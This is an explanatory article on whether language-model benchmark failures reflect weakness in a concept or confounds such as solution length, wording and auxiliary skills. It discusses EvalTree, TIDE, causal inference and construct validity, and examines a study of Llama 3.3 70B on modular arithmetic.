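# Does a language model fail because of the concept? Separating concept weakness from wording, length and auxiliary skills

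## How concept labels turn test results into a list of weaknesses

Language models are the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, to measure what a model can do. Each question and its reference answer form an *item*. The model's solve rate is the share of items it answers correctly, and most published comparisons of models use only that number.

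MATH is a typical benchmark, and much of the work on model weaknesses uses it. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. In one item, the model must work out how many different pairs Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The reference answer is 7, since there is one all-yellow pair and six pairs of different colours. The model writes out a solution and puts its final answer in a box, and a program compares that answer with the reference, accepting variants such as 0.5 for 1/2. Every item also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5 and one of seven subject names, such as Algebra, Geometry, or Counting and Probability. A subject name is a *concept label*, a tag for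 the topic or skill that an item is supposed to test. All the items in a benchmark that share a label make up a *slice*.

An overall score can hide large differences between concepts. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (Didolkar, Goyal et al., 2024), GPT-4, with worked examples in the prompt, scored 53.9% on MATH overall, 74.3% on Prealgebra and 27.0% on Intermediate Algebra. Models with nearly equal overall scores can also differ sharply on individual skills. *Unearthing Skill-level Insights for Understanding Trade-offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran et al., 2025) sorted 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks by skill and compared three models whose overall accuracies were within 0.4% of each other. Gemini 1.5 Pro was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law.

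These models are old, and today's leading models have few failures on MATH left to sort. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports top scores between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a 500-item subset, a range smaller than the measurement error. The methods below apply to any benchmark with item-by-item results, including benchmarks that are still hard for current models.

### Where concept labels come from

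The simplest concept labels to obtain are those that come with the benchmark, such as MATH's seven subjects. They require no extra labeling, but they are broad. A low score in Geometry does not show whether the model struggles with circles, volumes or trigonometry.

A language model can produce finer labels by reading each item. Didolkar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the skill behind every training problem in MATH and got about 5,000 names for 7,500 problems, many of them too specific to recur. One problem about a triangle and its inscribed circle was labelled "understanding_of_triangle_properties_and_circle_radius_calculation". GPT-4 then merged the names into 117 broader ones and relabelled the items, which put this problem under "understanding_of_triangles". Both names fit the problem, but the choice of how fine to make the labels determines which slice a failure counts against. Moayeri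 and colleagues extract the skills from a model's written explanation of how to solve the item, which lets one item carry several labels. QualEval, a method from 2024, uses a model to write a short list of capabilities for the whole benchmark and then assigns items to them by linear programming. TextDiff, an adaptation of the method in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), shows a model a sample of failed items and a sample of solved ones and asks it how the failed items differ.

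Clustering does not need a list of topics fixed in advance. *SKILLVERSE* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to criticise each answer, breaks the criticism into single judgments (for example, that the model failed to identify cities in Eastern Europe) and merges similar judgments step by step into a tree. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups test items by which of 18 models pass or fail them, and describes each group only afterwards.

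Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, take the labels from inside the model. Their method, Competency Gaps, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. An automatic procedure gives each feature a short description. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the dictionary holds more than 45,000 features. The score of concept $c$ on a benchmark is

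$$\frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

where $m_i$ is the model's score on item $i$ and $s_{c,i}$ is the average activation of the feature over the item's text. This is a weighted solve rate: an item counts towards a concept in proportion to how strongly its text activates the feature. Membership in a slice becomes a matter of degree, and every item belongs to many slices at once. Among the low-scoring concepts for Llama 3.1 8B were polite refusals of inappropriate requests, historical dates and "Mathematical addition operator in calculations".

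### EvalTree

Turning labelled results into a list of weaknesses also requires deciding which scores are low enough to report. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the full procedure for turning item-by-item results into a *weakness profile*, its term for a list of concepts, described in words, on which a model performs poorly.

EvalTree first uses a language model, GPT-4o mini by default, to annotate each test item. The model reads the item with its reference solution and writes one phrase describing the skill required, without the question's details. An embedding model then converts each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings have vectors that are close together.

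The third step is recursive clustering. EvalTree uses the K-means algorithm to divide the vectors of all the items into groups around central points. It tries every number of groups from two to ten and keeps the division with the best silhouette score, which measures how tight and well separated the groups are. It then divides each group in the same way until only single items remain. The result is a tree with the whole benchmark at the root and one item at each leaf. Finally, a language model works up from the leaves, describing each node by summarising the descriptions beneath it.

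The method uses the test results only at this stage, to calculate a solve rate at each node. On MATH, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the items at the node for calculating combinations and arrangements of elements, and 49.1% of those at the node for analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

To decide which nodes count as weak, the user picks a threshold $\tau$, and EvalTree runs a binomial test at every node. Suppose the model solved $k$ of the node's $n$ items. The test asks how probable a result that poor would be if the model's true solve rate were exactly $\tau$:

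$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, \tau^{j} (1-\tau)^{n-j}$$

A node counts as significantly weak if this probability is below 0.05. With a threshold of 60%, a node of 20 items counts as weak if the model answers seven or fewer correctly, since seven correct answers give a probability of 0.021 and eight give 0.057. A node of five items counts as weak only if the model gets all five wrong.

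EvalTree then walks down from the root to extract the low-scoring nodes. It adds a node to the profile if the node has at least five items, passes the test, and has no direct child with 20 or more items that fails it. The condition on children keeps the entries specific. If a model scores low on algebra overall but does well on the four basic operations within it, "algebra" would be a misleading entry, so the search moves further down. After extracting a node, EvalTree skips everything beneath it, so no item counts towards two weaknesses. For Llama 3.1 8B, one profile of ten entries included polynomial equations and their complex roots, where the model solved 16.7% of the relevant test items, and recursive relationships and sequences, where it solved 25.0%.

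EvalTree runs a test at every node and does not correct for multiple comparisons, which limits what we can conclude from a profile. If 200 nodes all had a true solve rate exactly at the threshold, we would expect up to ten to pass by chance. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave users to allow for it when choosing $\tau$.

The other limit is that each item is assigned to a single branch. Another MATH problem asks for the product of the real parts of the two solutions to $x^2 + 2x = i$. The reference solution completes the square, takes a square root in the complex plane and finishes with a half-angle identity from trigonometry. The item's annotation may mention all three steps, but clustering still places the item on one branch. If that branch is complex numbers and a model gets the half-angle identity wrong, the failure lowers the model's score for complex numbers.

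Zeng and colleagues tested whether EvalTree can find known weaknesses. They simulated the MATH results of an invented model with ten planted weaknesses, setting the chance of a correct answer at $0.7 \times d^{m}$, where $m$ is the number of planted weaknesses that an item touches and $d$ is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5. For most profile lengths, EvalTree recovered the planted list more accurately than QualEval or TextDiff did. This is good evidence that the clustering and the search work. In the simulation, though, only the planted weaknesses make one item harder than another, whereas real failures may also come from long solutions, awkward wording or wrong answer keys.

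### TIDE

EvalTree builds its tree from the meaning of the skill phrases and uses the test results afterwards. But models may do well on one item and badly on another that sounds similar, and the tree then divides the benchmark in unhelpful places. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the results to choose where to divide it.

At each node of a TIDE tree a language model reads the items and their reference answers and proposes ten different rules for dividing them, each with two to five groups. It then sorts every item under each rule. It never sees how any model answered. TIDE scores the ten divisions against the evaluated models' results with a gain formula, whose idea is

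$$G = \alpha \,(\text{fall in variance within each model}) + (1-\alpha)\,(\text{rise in spread between models})$$

The first term is higher for groups in which a model performs consistently. For right-or-wrong scores, a model with solve rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is greatest when it solves half the items. If a model solves 50% of the items at a node, its variance there is 0.25. A rule that divides those items into equal halves with solve rates of 90% and 10% reduces the variance in each half to 0.09, a gain of 0.16. A rule that leaves both halves at 50% has no gain. The second term is higher for groups in which the models' average scores are further apart than before the division. The two terms have equal weight by default, and a further factor lowers the score of uneven divisions. TIDE keeps the rule with the highest score and repeats the process within each group.

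Chen and colleagues applied this to several earlier-generation models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On DROP, a benchmark of questions that require counting, arithmetic and similar operations on a text passage, the two models' total scores differed by only 0.7 points, but GPT-5.4 scored 41.2 points lower than GPT-5.2 on the leaf for large-number computation.

The reliability of that figure depends on how many items the leaf contains. A gap of 41.2 points could come from 7 items out of 17 or 42 out of 102. TIDE's default settings require at least 100 items in a group, and a gap that large would be hard to attribute to chance in a group of that size. But some of the reported leaf scores seem to come from far fewer items. On contract law, GPT-5.4 scored 88.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.8%, which match eight and seven correct answers out of nine.

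### What held-out items can confirm

Checking whether the pattern recurs on new items is a stronger test than looking at any single gap. Chen and colleagues sampled 3,000 items from each of four benchmarks, built the trees on half of them and held out the other half. They ranked each model's weak leaves by severity on both halves and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders agree perfectly. Across five models and four benchmarks, the correlations ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 for TIDE and from −0.87 to 1.00 for EvalTree. Weak leaves from a tree built on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, also scored 1.6 to 7.8 points below average on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, depending on the model.

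A ranking that holds up in this way shows an association between a kind of item and failure by this model, and that association will probably recur. This is enough for some purposes. Moayeri and colleagues sent each held-out item to the model that was strongest on the skills the item involved, and accuracy rose by 3%. The gain did not depend on why that model was strong.

Chen and colleagues go further and take the stable ranking, together with the size of the drop on weak leaves, as a sign of a "genuine capability gap", which is more than the check can support. Both halves are drawn at random from the same benchmark, so if items on large numbers tend to have longer passages, that will be true in both halves. One of TIDE's control experiments also shows that a ranking can be stable without a large drop. When Chen and colleagues picked at random among the proposed rules, the rank correlation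 barely moved, from 0.94 to 0.93, although the weak leaves fell only 1.5 points below the total instead of 13.6.

The rules don't have to be about topics either. The prompt for proposing them suggests complexity and answer format as well as subject matter. One published tree first divides a set of reasoning puzzles by answer format (a multiple-choice letter, a yes or no, a short text or a number). It then divides the multiple-choice puzzles by how many people or objects the solver has to keep track of. A model may consistently do badly on one of these groups without lacking any concept that its puzzles share.

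Bohacek and colleagues describe a similar problem in their own method, which they call the "hard-question confound." A concept can score low only because it appears in the hardest items. Zeng and colleagues ran into another problem on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. An apparent weakness of GPT-4 there turned out to reflect the voters' preferences. Zeng and colleagues still raised a model's score by training it on its listed weaknesses, which shows that a profile can be useful whatever the reason for the failures.

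The same doubt applies to GPT-4o mini's 49.1% on geometry with trigonometry. MATH supplies its diagrams as code in a drawing language called Asymptote, so the model may have to reconstruct a figure from text before it can start on the trigonometry. The items may also be harder than the counting items, or need longer solutions. The score doesn't show whether the model would still fail the trigonometry items more often if they matched the counting items in all these respects.

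## What it means to say that a concept caused a failure

To say that a concept caused a model to fail an item means that the model would have solved a second item that matched the first in everything except the concept. In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026) use a language model to guess which concepts lie behind another model's failures, and they warn that such links "are not necessarily causal". A model can fail an item labelled "modular arithmetic" because of the item's phrasing, the length of its solution, or some other skill it requires.

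Statisticians have a standard notation for claims of this kind. In the version that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out, every unit $u$ has two potential responses: $Y_t(u)$ if it receives a treatment $t$, and $Y_c(u)$ if it receives a control condition $c$ instead. The causal effect of the treatment on that unit is

$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

For test items, let $Y$ be 1 if the model fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $t$ be the version of the item with the concept and $c$ the version without it. An effect of 1 means that the model fails with the concept and succeeds without it. Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. The claim "number theory caused the failure" is therefore incomplete until we name the alternative, since a model may do worse on number theory than on basic algebra but better than on geometry.

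Nobody can observe how the same unit responds to both a treatment and its alternative, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. A child who has spent a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also have spent that year on the standard one. This problem is largely avoidable with language models. A researcher can give a model both versions of an item in separate conversations, and if the model's weights stay fixed and the conversations share no memory, neither run affects the other. Answers may vary between attempts, so it makes sense to compare solve rates over many attempts.

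### Why the matching item is hard to write

The second version is hard to write. Suppose an item asks for the remainder when $3^{20}$ is divided by 7. The remainders of the powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so $3^{20}$ leaves the same remainder as $3^2$, which is 2. If we take out the division, the item becomes "What is $3^{20}$?", and the answer is 3,486,784,401. This removes the modular arithmetic, but it also removes the shortcut and lengthens the answer from one digit to ten. If the model solves one version and fails the other, any of these changes could be the reason.

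Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, ran into this problem with primary-school arithmetic. In one item, Mark has 12 trees in his backyard and plants 13 more, and the model must give the total. They could change the numbers and keep the rest of the text, or swap in a different story that still calls for addition. But they could not turn the addition into a subtraction without also changing the words, because Mark would have to lose trees instead of planting them.

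They settled for an indirect estimate, measuring how much a model's answers changed when the new story called for a different operation and how much they changed when it called for the same one. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how far the model responds to the operation itself. Of the thirteen GPT-type models they tested, all now old, the largest GPT-3 models did far better than the rest, both at adjusting to changes that altered the correct answer and at ignoring changes that did not. Addition and subtraction are already hard to swap without changing anything else in the problem, and number theory and geometry will be harder.

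A more basic doubt is whether a topic can be a cause at all. Holland requires that a cause could have been different for the same unit, and concludes that a student's schooling can cause a test score but the student's race or gender cannot. An item about remainders, rewritten to be about circles, is arguably no longer the same item. Epidemiologists have a similar dispute about race. According to *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, many object to calling race a cause because no well-defined intervention changes a person's race, while others deny that a cause requires such an intervention. Some accept experiments that vary only the race stated on a job application.

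Test items allow a similar solution, because an item's writer can vary the topic while keeping the length, answer format and size of the numbers to a fixed specification. The unit is then the specification, and the effect of the topic is an average over many items written to it. This supports a claim about a model's failures on a topic in general, but not about any single failure.

### The gap between two slices

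Benchmarks rarely contain matched items of this kind. Their results give the observed gap:

$$P(\text{fail} \mid \text{label}) - P(\text{fail} \mid \text{no label})$$

The two groups contain different items, so the gap in failure rates equals the average causal effect only if, apart from the concept, the model would fail both groups equally often. That would hold on average if item writers assigned topics to specifications at random, but benchmark builders collect items from wherever they find good ones.

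An invented example shows how much the two quantities can differ. A benchmark has 100 number theory items, 80 of them with long solutions, and 100 items on other topics, 20 with long solutions. The model solves 90% of the short items and 50% of the long ones, whatever the topic.

| | Short solutions | Long solutions | Whole slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 18 of 20 (90%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 58 of 100 |
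| Other topics | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 82 of 100 |

The model fails 42% of the number theory items and 18% of the others, an observed gap of 24 percentage points. With a threshold of 70%, EvalTree's binomial test would classify the number theory slice as significantly weak. But when solutions are equally long, the gap is zero. The share of items with long solutions is 60 points higher in number theory than in the other topics, and a long solution lowers the solve rate by 40 points. Together, these differences account for the whole gap (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24).

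Real results would be noisier. With only 20 long items outside number theory, the comparison between long items would have a margin of error of about ±25 points, so the topic could have a sizeable effect even if the measured gap were zero.

To say what produced the gap, we need a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Suppose the builders of the benchmark took most of their number theory problems from a competition whose problems tend to be long. The graph then has arrows from the source competition to the topic, from the source to length, and from length to failure, but none from the topic to failure. Length is a *confounder*, a property that is associated with the concept label and also affects failure, which makes the concept appear to cause failure. Comparing items of equal length removes this false link. Researchers can also use regression to adjust for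 several such properties at once, or design item sets in which these properties are not associated with the concept label.

A request's specificity, like its length, can cause a failure that is wrongly attributed to the concept. *PROMPT2BOX* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes a good romantic story but a poor romantic adventure story about a robot. A clustering method groups the two requests because their subjects are similar. The poor story lowers the group's average, so the method flags romantic stories as a weakness, even though the model can write them and does badly only when the request adds further constraints.

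### When the concept itself makes the items long

The same table could also arise if number theory items are long because the subject demands it, for instance because a solution has to treat every possible remainder as a separate case. The topic then makes items longer, and the length makes failure more likely. In this case length is a *mediator*, a property through which the concept makes items harder. The topic does cause the extra failures, and adjusting for length removes a real effect from the estimate.

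Both histories produce the same table, so no analysis of it can tell them apart. To do that, we have to know how the items came to be long. Research on health inequalities faces the same choice. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* explains that researchers can treat socioeconomic position as a confounder of the link between race and health, or as one of the ways in which race affects health. On the second reading, adjusting for it "overcontrols", leaving only the part of race's effect that does not pass through socioeconomic position.

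Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives these quantities exact definitions. The *total effect* of a cause is the difference it makes along all paths together. The *direct effect* is the difference it makes while the mediators stay fixed. If $x$ is number theory, $x^*$ is another topic and $z$ is a chosen length, the direct effect at that length is

$$E(Y_{x,z} - Y_{x^*,z})$$

where $Y_{x,z}$ is the outcome with both topic and length set. If length is a mediator in the example and nothing else differs between the slices, the total effect of number theory on failure is 24 points and the direct effect is zero. If length is a confounder, both are zero.

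Someone who wants to know where the model will fail needs the total effect. A teacher who sets the usual kind of number theory problems should expect the model's failure rate to be 24 points higher than on other topics, and telling that teacher that number theory is no problem "after adjusting for length" would be misleading. Deciding what to fix requires the direct effect. If it is zero, more training on number theory will probably achieve little, and training on long solutions in any topic is more likely to help.

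Pearl gives another reason to want the direct effect, using the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also promotes clots, so the pill prevents some clots by preventing pregnancies. Its total effect therefore depends on how many of the women would otherwise become pregnant, while its direct effect stays the same across populations. Similarly, the direct effect of number theory would predict failures better than the total effect on a benchmark whose number theory items are short.

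A direct effect may depend on the length at which we measure it. In a modified example, the model still solves 90% of short items on any topic, but it solves 40% of long number theory items and 60% of other long items. The direct effect is zero for short items and 20 points for long ones. If we average over the lengths found in the other topics, where a fifth of the items are long, the effect is 4 points. Pearl calls this the natural direct effect, because it leaves the mediator as it would have been without the cause. If we average over the lengths found in number theory instead, where four fifths of the items are long, the effect is 16 points. Anyone who reports a gap "at equal length" should therefore say which lengths they used.

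The length of the reference solution is a safer measure than the length of the model's own *reasoning chain*, the sequence of steps it writes before its answer. A model that does not notice the repeating remainders may work out $3^{20}$ in full and then divide, so its chain is long because it lacks the concept. Comparing it only with other long chains would hide that weakness. The reference solution's length is fixed before the model sees the item, although it can still be a mediator in the way described above.

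### Does the slice measure the concept?

Psychologists faced these problems long before language models existed, because a low score on a school test can also have many causes. They use the term *construct* for an attribute that nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies their ideas to language models, defines construct validity as whether a test measures what its designers intend.

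Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) names two main threats to validity. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, or its scores may also reflect things outside the construct, which Messick calls *construct-irrelevant variance*. Such variance can make a test too hard, as when a test of subject knowledge requires so much reading that poor readers get low marks. It can also make a test too easy, when clues in the question or familiar material lead people to the right answer. Either effect can produce a gap between slices. The number theory items may be too long, or many of the other items may have been in the model's training data, making its 82% too high.

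Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but US mathematics teachers' standards included both in a broader construct called mathematical power. We have to make the same decision about long case analysis. If it is part of what we mean by number theory, a model that loses track of the cases is weak in number theory. Calling length a mediator doesn't settle this, because the causal graph shows how the failures arise but not which steps on the path belong to the concept.

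*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. The paper treats correlations with other tests as secondary and argues that validation research should study how the attribute affects the score.

This definition keeps the item the same and varies the test-taker's command of the concept, whereas a comparison between matched items keeps the model the same and varies the concept in the item. A diagnosis of *concept weakness*, a lack in the model's command of the concept, also needs the first kind of comparison, because number theory may be a hard subject on which even a model with an excellent command of it would lose points. The natural test is to improve the model's command of the concept, change as little else as possible, and give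 it the same items again.

The number theory slice in the first example could well be valid by this definition. A model that knew no number theory would fail most of its items, so differences in knowledge would cause differences in the score. But the gap between 58% and 82% doesn't show a weakness in number theory, because length alone accounts for it. A test can be sensitive to the right attribute even when something else causes a particular low score.

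In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that the causal account is too demanding because it requires the attribute to exist inside the test-taker. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning or morality as an internal attribute, rather than just behave in ways that resemble them. Research on models' inner workings has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours. Freiesleben prefers an older approach, in which a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations with other constructs and with observable results.

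The objection applies more strongly to broad capabilities than to the concepts in a weakness profile. Freiesleben accepts that researchers have found mechanisms for some narrow cases, including addition, and modular arithmetic is closer to addition than to a broad capability such as morality. Comparing matched items also requires only two items and a record of the answers, with no assumption about what is inside the model.

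The network approach offers a useful check on existing data. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), it requires scores on tests of the same capability to rise and fall together across models, and to be distinguishable from scores on tests of other capabilities. If length caused the number theory failures, models' scores on that slice should track their scores on long geometry items at least as closely as their scores on short number theory items. That pattern would be a warning sign, but it would not prove that length is the cause, since models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

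### When a prediction is enough

For some purposes, a label that reliably predicts failure is useful whatever the cause. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, distinguish two kinds of decision. An official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast.

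Many decisions about language models, like the decision to carry an umbrella, require only a prediction. A company may want to know which questions to send to a different model, as in the routing experiment by Moayeri and colleagues, or which answers a person should check. For those decisions, the 58% is the right figure as long as new questions resemble the old ones. Messick makes the same point about school tests, where the reading load is no longer a flaw if the only aim is to predict performance in a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge.

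A predictor can even benefit from being wrong about the causes. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, starts from the standard breakdown of a prediction's expected squared error:

$$\text{error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{estimation variance}$$

Bias comes from using the wrong statistical model, and estimation variance comes from having limited data. Someone who wants to explain tries to reduce the bias, while someone who wants to predict only needs the sum of the two to be small. Predicting success from topic and length would mean estimating the solve rate for short number theory items from 20 cases, whereas predicting from topic alone would use 100. If length made only a point or two of difference, predicting from topic alone would probably be more accurate. With a difference of 40 points, it is much less accurate.

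The forecast also depends on the mix of items. If only 20% of the number theory items on a new benchmark had long solutions, the same model would score 82% on number theory and the supposed weakness would disappear, but a forecast based on solution length would still hold.

Deciding what to train the model on requires knowing what causes its failures, and so does rewriting prompts to avoid them. Telling users that a model does not understand number theory is also a claim about the cause. Even a successful repair can leave the cause unclear. If a developer trains the model on more number theory and its score rises, the model may have improved at long solutions in general, since the new items were probably long as well.

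Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* warns that models that forecast patients' outcomes can do harm when they guide treatment, and that hospitals should monitor what happens to patients as well as how accurate the forecasts are. Something similar could happen with a weakness profile. If a developer sends every number theory question to another model, and so stops collecting number theory data for the first one, the number theory label may predict the first model's failures even better at the next evaluation.

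## A diagnosis examined: Llama 3.3 and "modular arithmetic"

Fu and colleagues diagnosed Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta released in December 2024. It solved only 45% of a set of new problems on "modular arithmetic, divisibility, and integer properties", but 77% of the MATH benchmark. In their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, they acknowledge that the cause may be wording, long reasoning or an auxiliary skill (one that a problem requires but its label does not name) rather than the concept itself. The paper includes its prompts, hypotheses and sample problems, so we can check how well the result supports the diagnosis.

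### From failed problems to new ones

Fu and colleagues had Llama attempt every MATH problem five times and kept only the problems that it got wrong every time. To find out what the failures had in common, they used a method called Hypogenic. *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method to find patterns in labelled examples, such as hotel reviews marked as genuine or fake.

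In Hypogenic, a language model reads a few examples and proposes hypotheses in plain English. For each further example, the method takes the best hypotheses so far and asks the model to predict the label with the help of each one. It then updates their scores:

$$r_i = \text{accuracy}_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_i}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of examples used to test hypothesis $i$, and $t$ is the number of examples seen so far. The second term gives a bonus to hypotheses tested on few examples, and $\alpha$ sets the size of that bonus. Examples that too many hypotheses get wrong go into a pool, which the model later uses to propose new hypotheses.

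Zhou and colleagues planted a simple rule in one dataset (customers buy shoes that match their shirt), and all three models they tried found it. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) reports weaker results for Hypogenic with GPT-4o on two other datasets with planted rules, 51.7% and 73.3%.

In the Llama study, each example was a MATH problem with Llama's answer, labeled correct or incorrect. Fu and colleagues used five lists of concepts, ranging from seven broad subjects to dozens of narrow skills, and told Hypogenic to use only the names on the list. They had a language model extract four of the lists from MATH and took the fifth, the baseline, from earlier work by Shah and colleagues. They put two high-scoring hypotheses from each list into a prompt and had Llama itself write new problems. After removing flawed problems, they took the answers from three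 stronger models and checked them by hand. Llama attempted 20 problems for each hypothesis.

| Concept list | Concepts in the hypothesis | Hypothesis accuracy | Llama's solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline skills | Calculation and conversion | 0.818 | 90% |
| Baseline skills | Coordinate geometry with graph interpretation | 0.816 | 95% |
| Extremely low detail | Geometry with algebra | 0.834 | 70% |
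| Extremely low detail | Prealgebra with algebra | 0.830 | 90% |
| Low detail | Modular arithmetic, divisibility, integer properties | 0.823 | 45% |
| Low detail | Spatial reasoning, geometric theorems | 0.823 | 60% |
| Medium detail | Function evaluation and composition | 0.823 | 90% |
| Medium detail | Linear equations and systems | 0.820 | 95% |
| High detail | Function evaluation and basic transformations | 0.794 | 55% |
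| High detail | Integer arithmetic | 0.788 | 95% |

### How much 20 problems can show

The 45% stands for nine correct answers out of 20. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a solve rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ problems, with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For nine out of 20, the interval runs from 26% to 66%, so Llama's solve rate on problems of this kind could be anywhere in that range but is unlikely to be 77%. If the true rate were 77%, Llama would get nine or fewer right in only about one in 500 sets of 20, and the chance of seeing at least one such result in ten sets would be about 2%.

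The ten sets also differ by more than chance can explain. By a chi-squared test, the probability of differences this large would be less than one in a thousand if the sets were equally hard. The order of the hardest sets is much less certain. Modular arithmetic and spatial reasoning differ by three problems, or 15 points, with a margin of error of about 31 points.

The 77% figure is a doubtful baseline, however. Fu and colleagues took it from Meta instead of calculating it from their own five attempts per problem, so it may reflect different settings. It also covers problems that people wrote for competitions, while Llama wrote the new ones. Across all ten sets, Llama solved 78.5% of the new problems, about the same as on MATH. It solved at least 90% on six sets, although each set came from a hypothesis that Llama was prone to fail on that concept. Llama had failed MATH problems that involve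 integer arithmetic, but it solved 19 of the 20 new problems written for that concept.

Fu and colleagues also conclude that more accurate hypotheses lead to harder problems. In each of the five pairs, the more accurate hypothesis did produce the lower solve rate, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But the accuracies within a pair differ by less than 0.01, and in two pairs the solve rates differ by a single problem. Across all ten hypotheses, the correlation between accuracy and solve rate is −0.05, so accuracy barely predicts which of the ten sets will be hard.

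### What the problems asked

Two of the hypotheses name almost the same concept. Llama solved 90% of the problems for function evaluation and composition, but 55% of those for function evaluation and basic transformations. If the two sets were equally hard, a gap this large would appear only about 3% of the time, though it is weaker evidence than that figure suggests because it was picked out after seeing the results. If a weakness in evaluating functions caused the failures, Llama should have struggled with both sets.

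The sample problems suggest a simpler explanation. None of the 20 problems printed for function evaluation and composition contains a function to evaluate or compose. Most are word problems and linear equations, such as finding how many weeks Tom must save to buy a bike. Either Llama did not follow the hypothesis when it wrote them, or the paper prints the linear equations list under the wrong heading.

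The problems on basic transformations do involve functions, but about five of their formulas seem to be missing brackets. One problem is to evaluate "abs(f-19)/f+7" at $f = 10$. Read literally, this gives 9/10 + 7, or 7.9, but the intended divisor may have been $f + 7$, which gives 9/17. Llama failed nine problems in this set, and some of those failures may come from reading a formula differently from the answer key.

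The sample problems for modular arithmetic are much more varied than their label suggests. One is to find the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 25, which takes two lines once you notice that $7^2$ is one less than 50. Another is to count the remainders $x$ can leave on division by 23 if $3x^2 + 2y^2$ leaves 15, which means checking a dozen possible squares. A third is to count the six-digit numbers whose digit sum is a multiple of 7. The divisibility is trivial and almost all the work is counting, so a model could fail through weak combinatorics or a slip in a long sum. The list also includes the equation $9x \equiv 30 \pmod{99}$, which has no solution because 9 divides both $9x$ and 99 but not 30, so no answer could be marked correct unless the answer key lists it as unsolvable.

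The sample problems for calculation and conversion are far shorter and easier than those for modular arithmetic. In one, eight friends share 48 pieces of candy, and the task is to find how many each gets. The prompt told Llama to make the problems challenging and suggested combining several steps or skills in one problem. Llama seems to have done this for modular arithmetic but not for calculation, so the two sets differ in length and auxiliary skills as well as in topic.

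A control set would have helped. Fu and colleagues could have had Llama write problems on a concept that Hypogenic had not linked to failure, with the same number of steps as the modular arithmetic problems. The other nine sets are a partial control, since they show that asking for challenging problems doesn't by itself lower the solve rate to 45%. But nobody matched them for difficulty, and all nine came from supposed weaknesses.

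### What a hypothesis's accuracy measures

Hypogenic could hardly have attributed the failures to anything except a concept. The prompts ruled out any hypothesis that gave a reason for the failures or named a condition under which they occur, such as that Llama fails on some concept "when the problem is complex". Length and wording were not on the lists, so they were never considered as alternatives to modular arithmetic.

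The closest rival to modular arithmetic on the low-detail list was "Multi-step reasoning, deduction, diagram use". Combined with sequences and function analysis, it scored 0.826, slightly higher than modular arithmetic's 0.823. The paper says that the new problems come from the two most accurate hypotheses on each list, but it reports none for this one.

A difference of 0.003 means little in any case. The score for modular arithmetic fits 116 correct predictions out of 141, which gives a standard error of about 0.03. Hypogenic tests only the leading hypotheses on each new example, so hypotheses are also scored on different examples. Another list has three differently worded versions of the hypothesis that Llama is likely to fail on problems that combine prealgebra and algebra, and they scored 0.83, 0.81 and 0.64.

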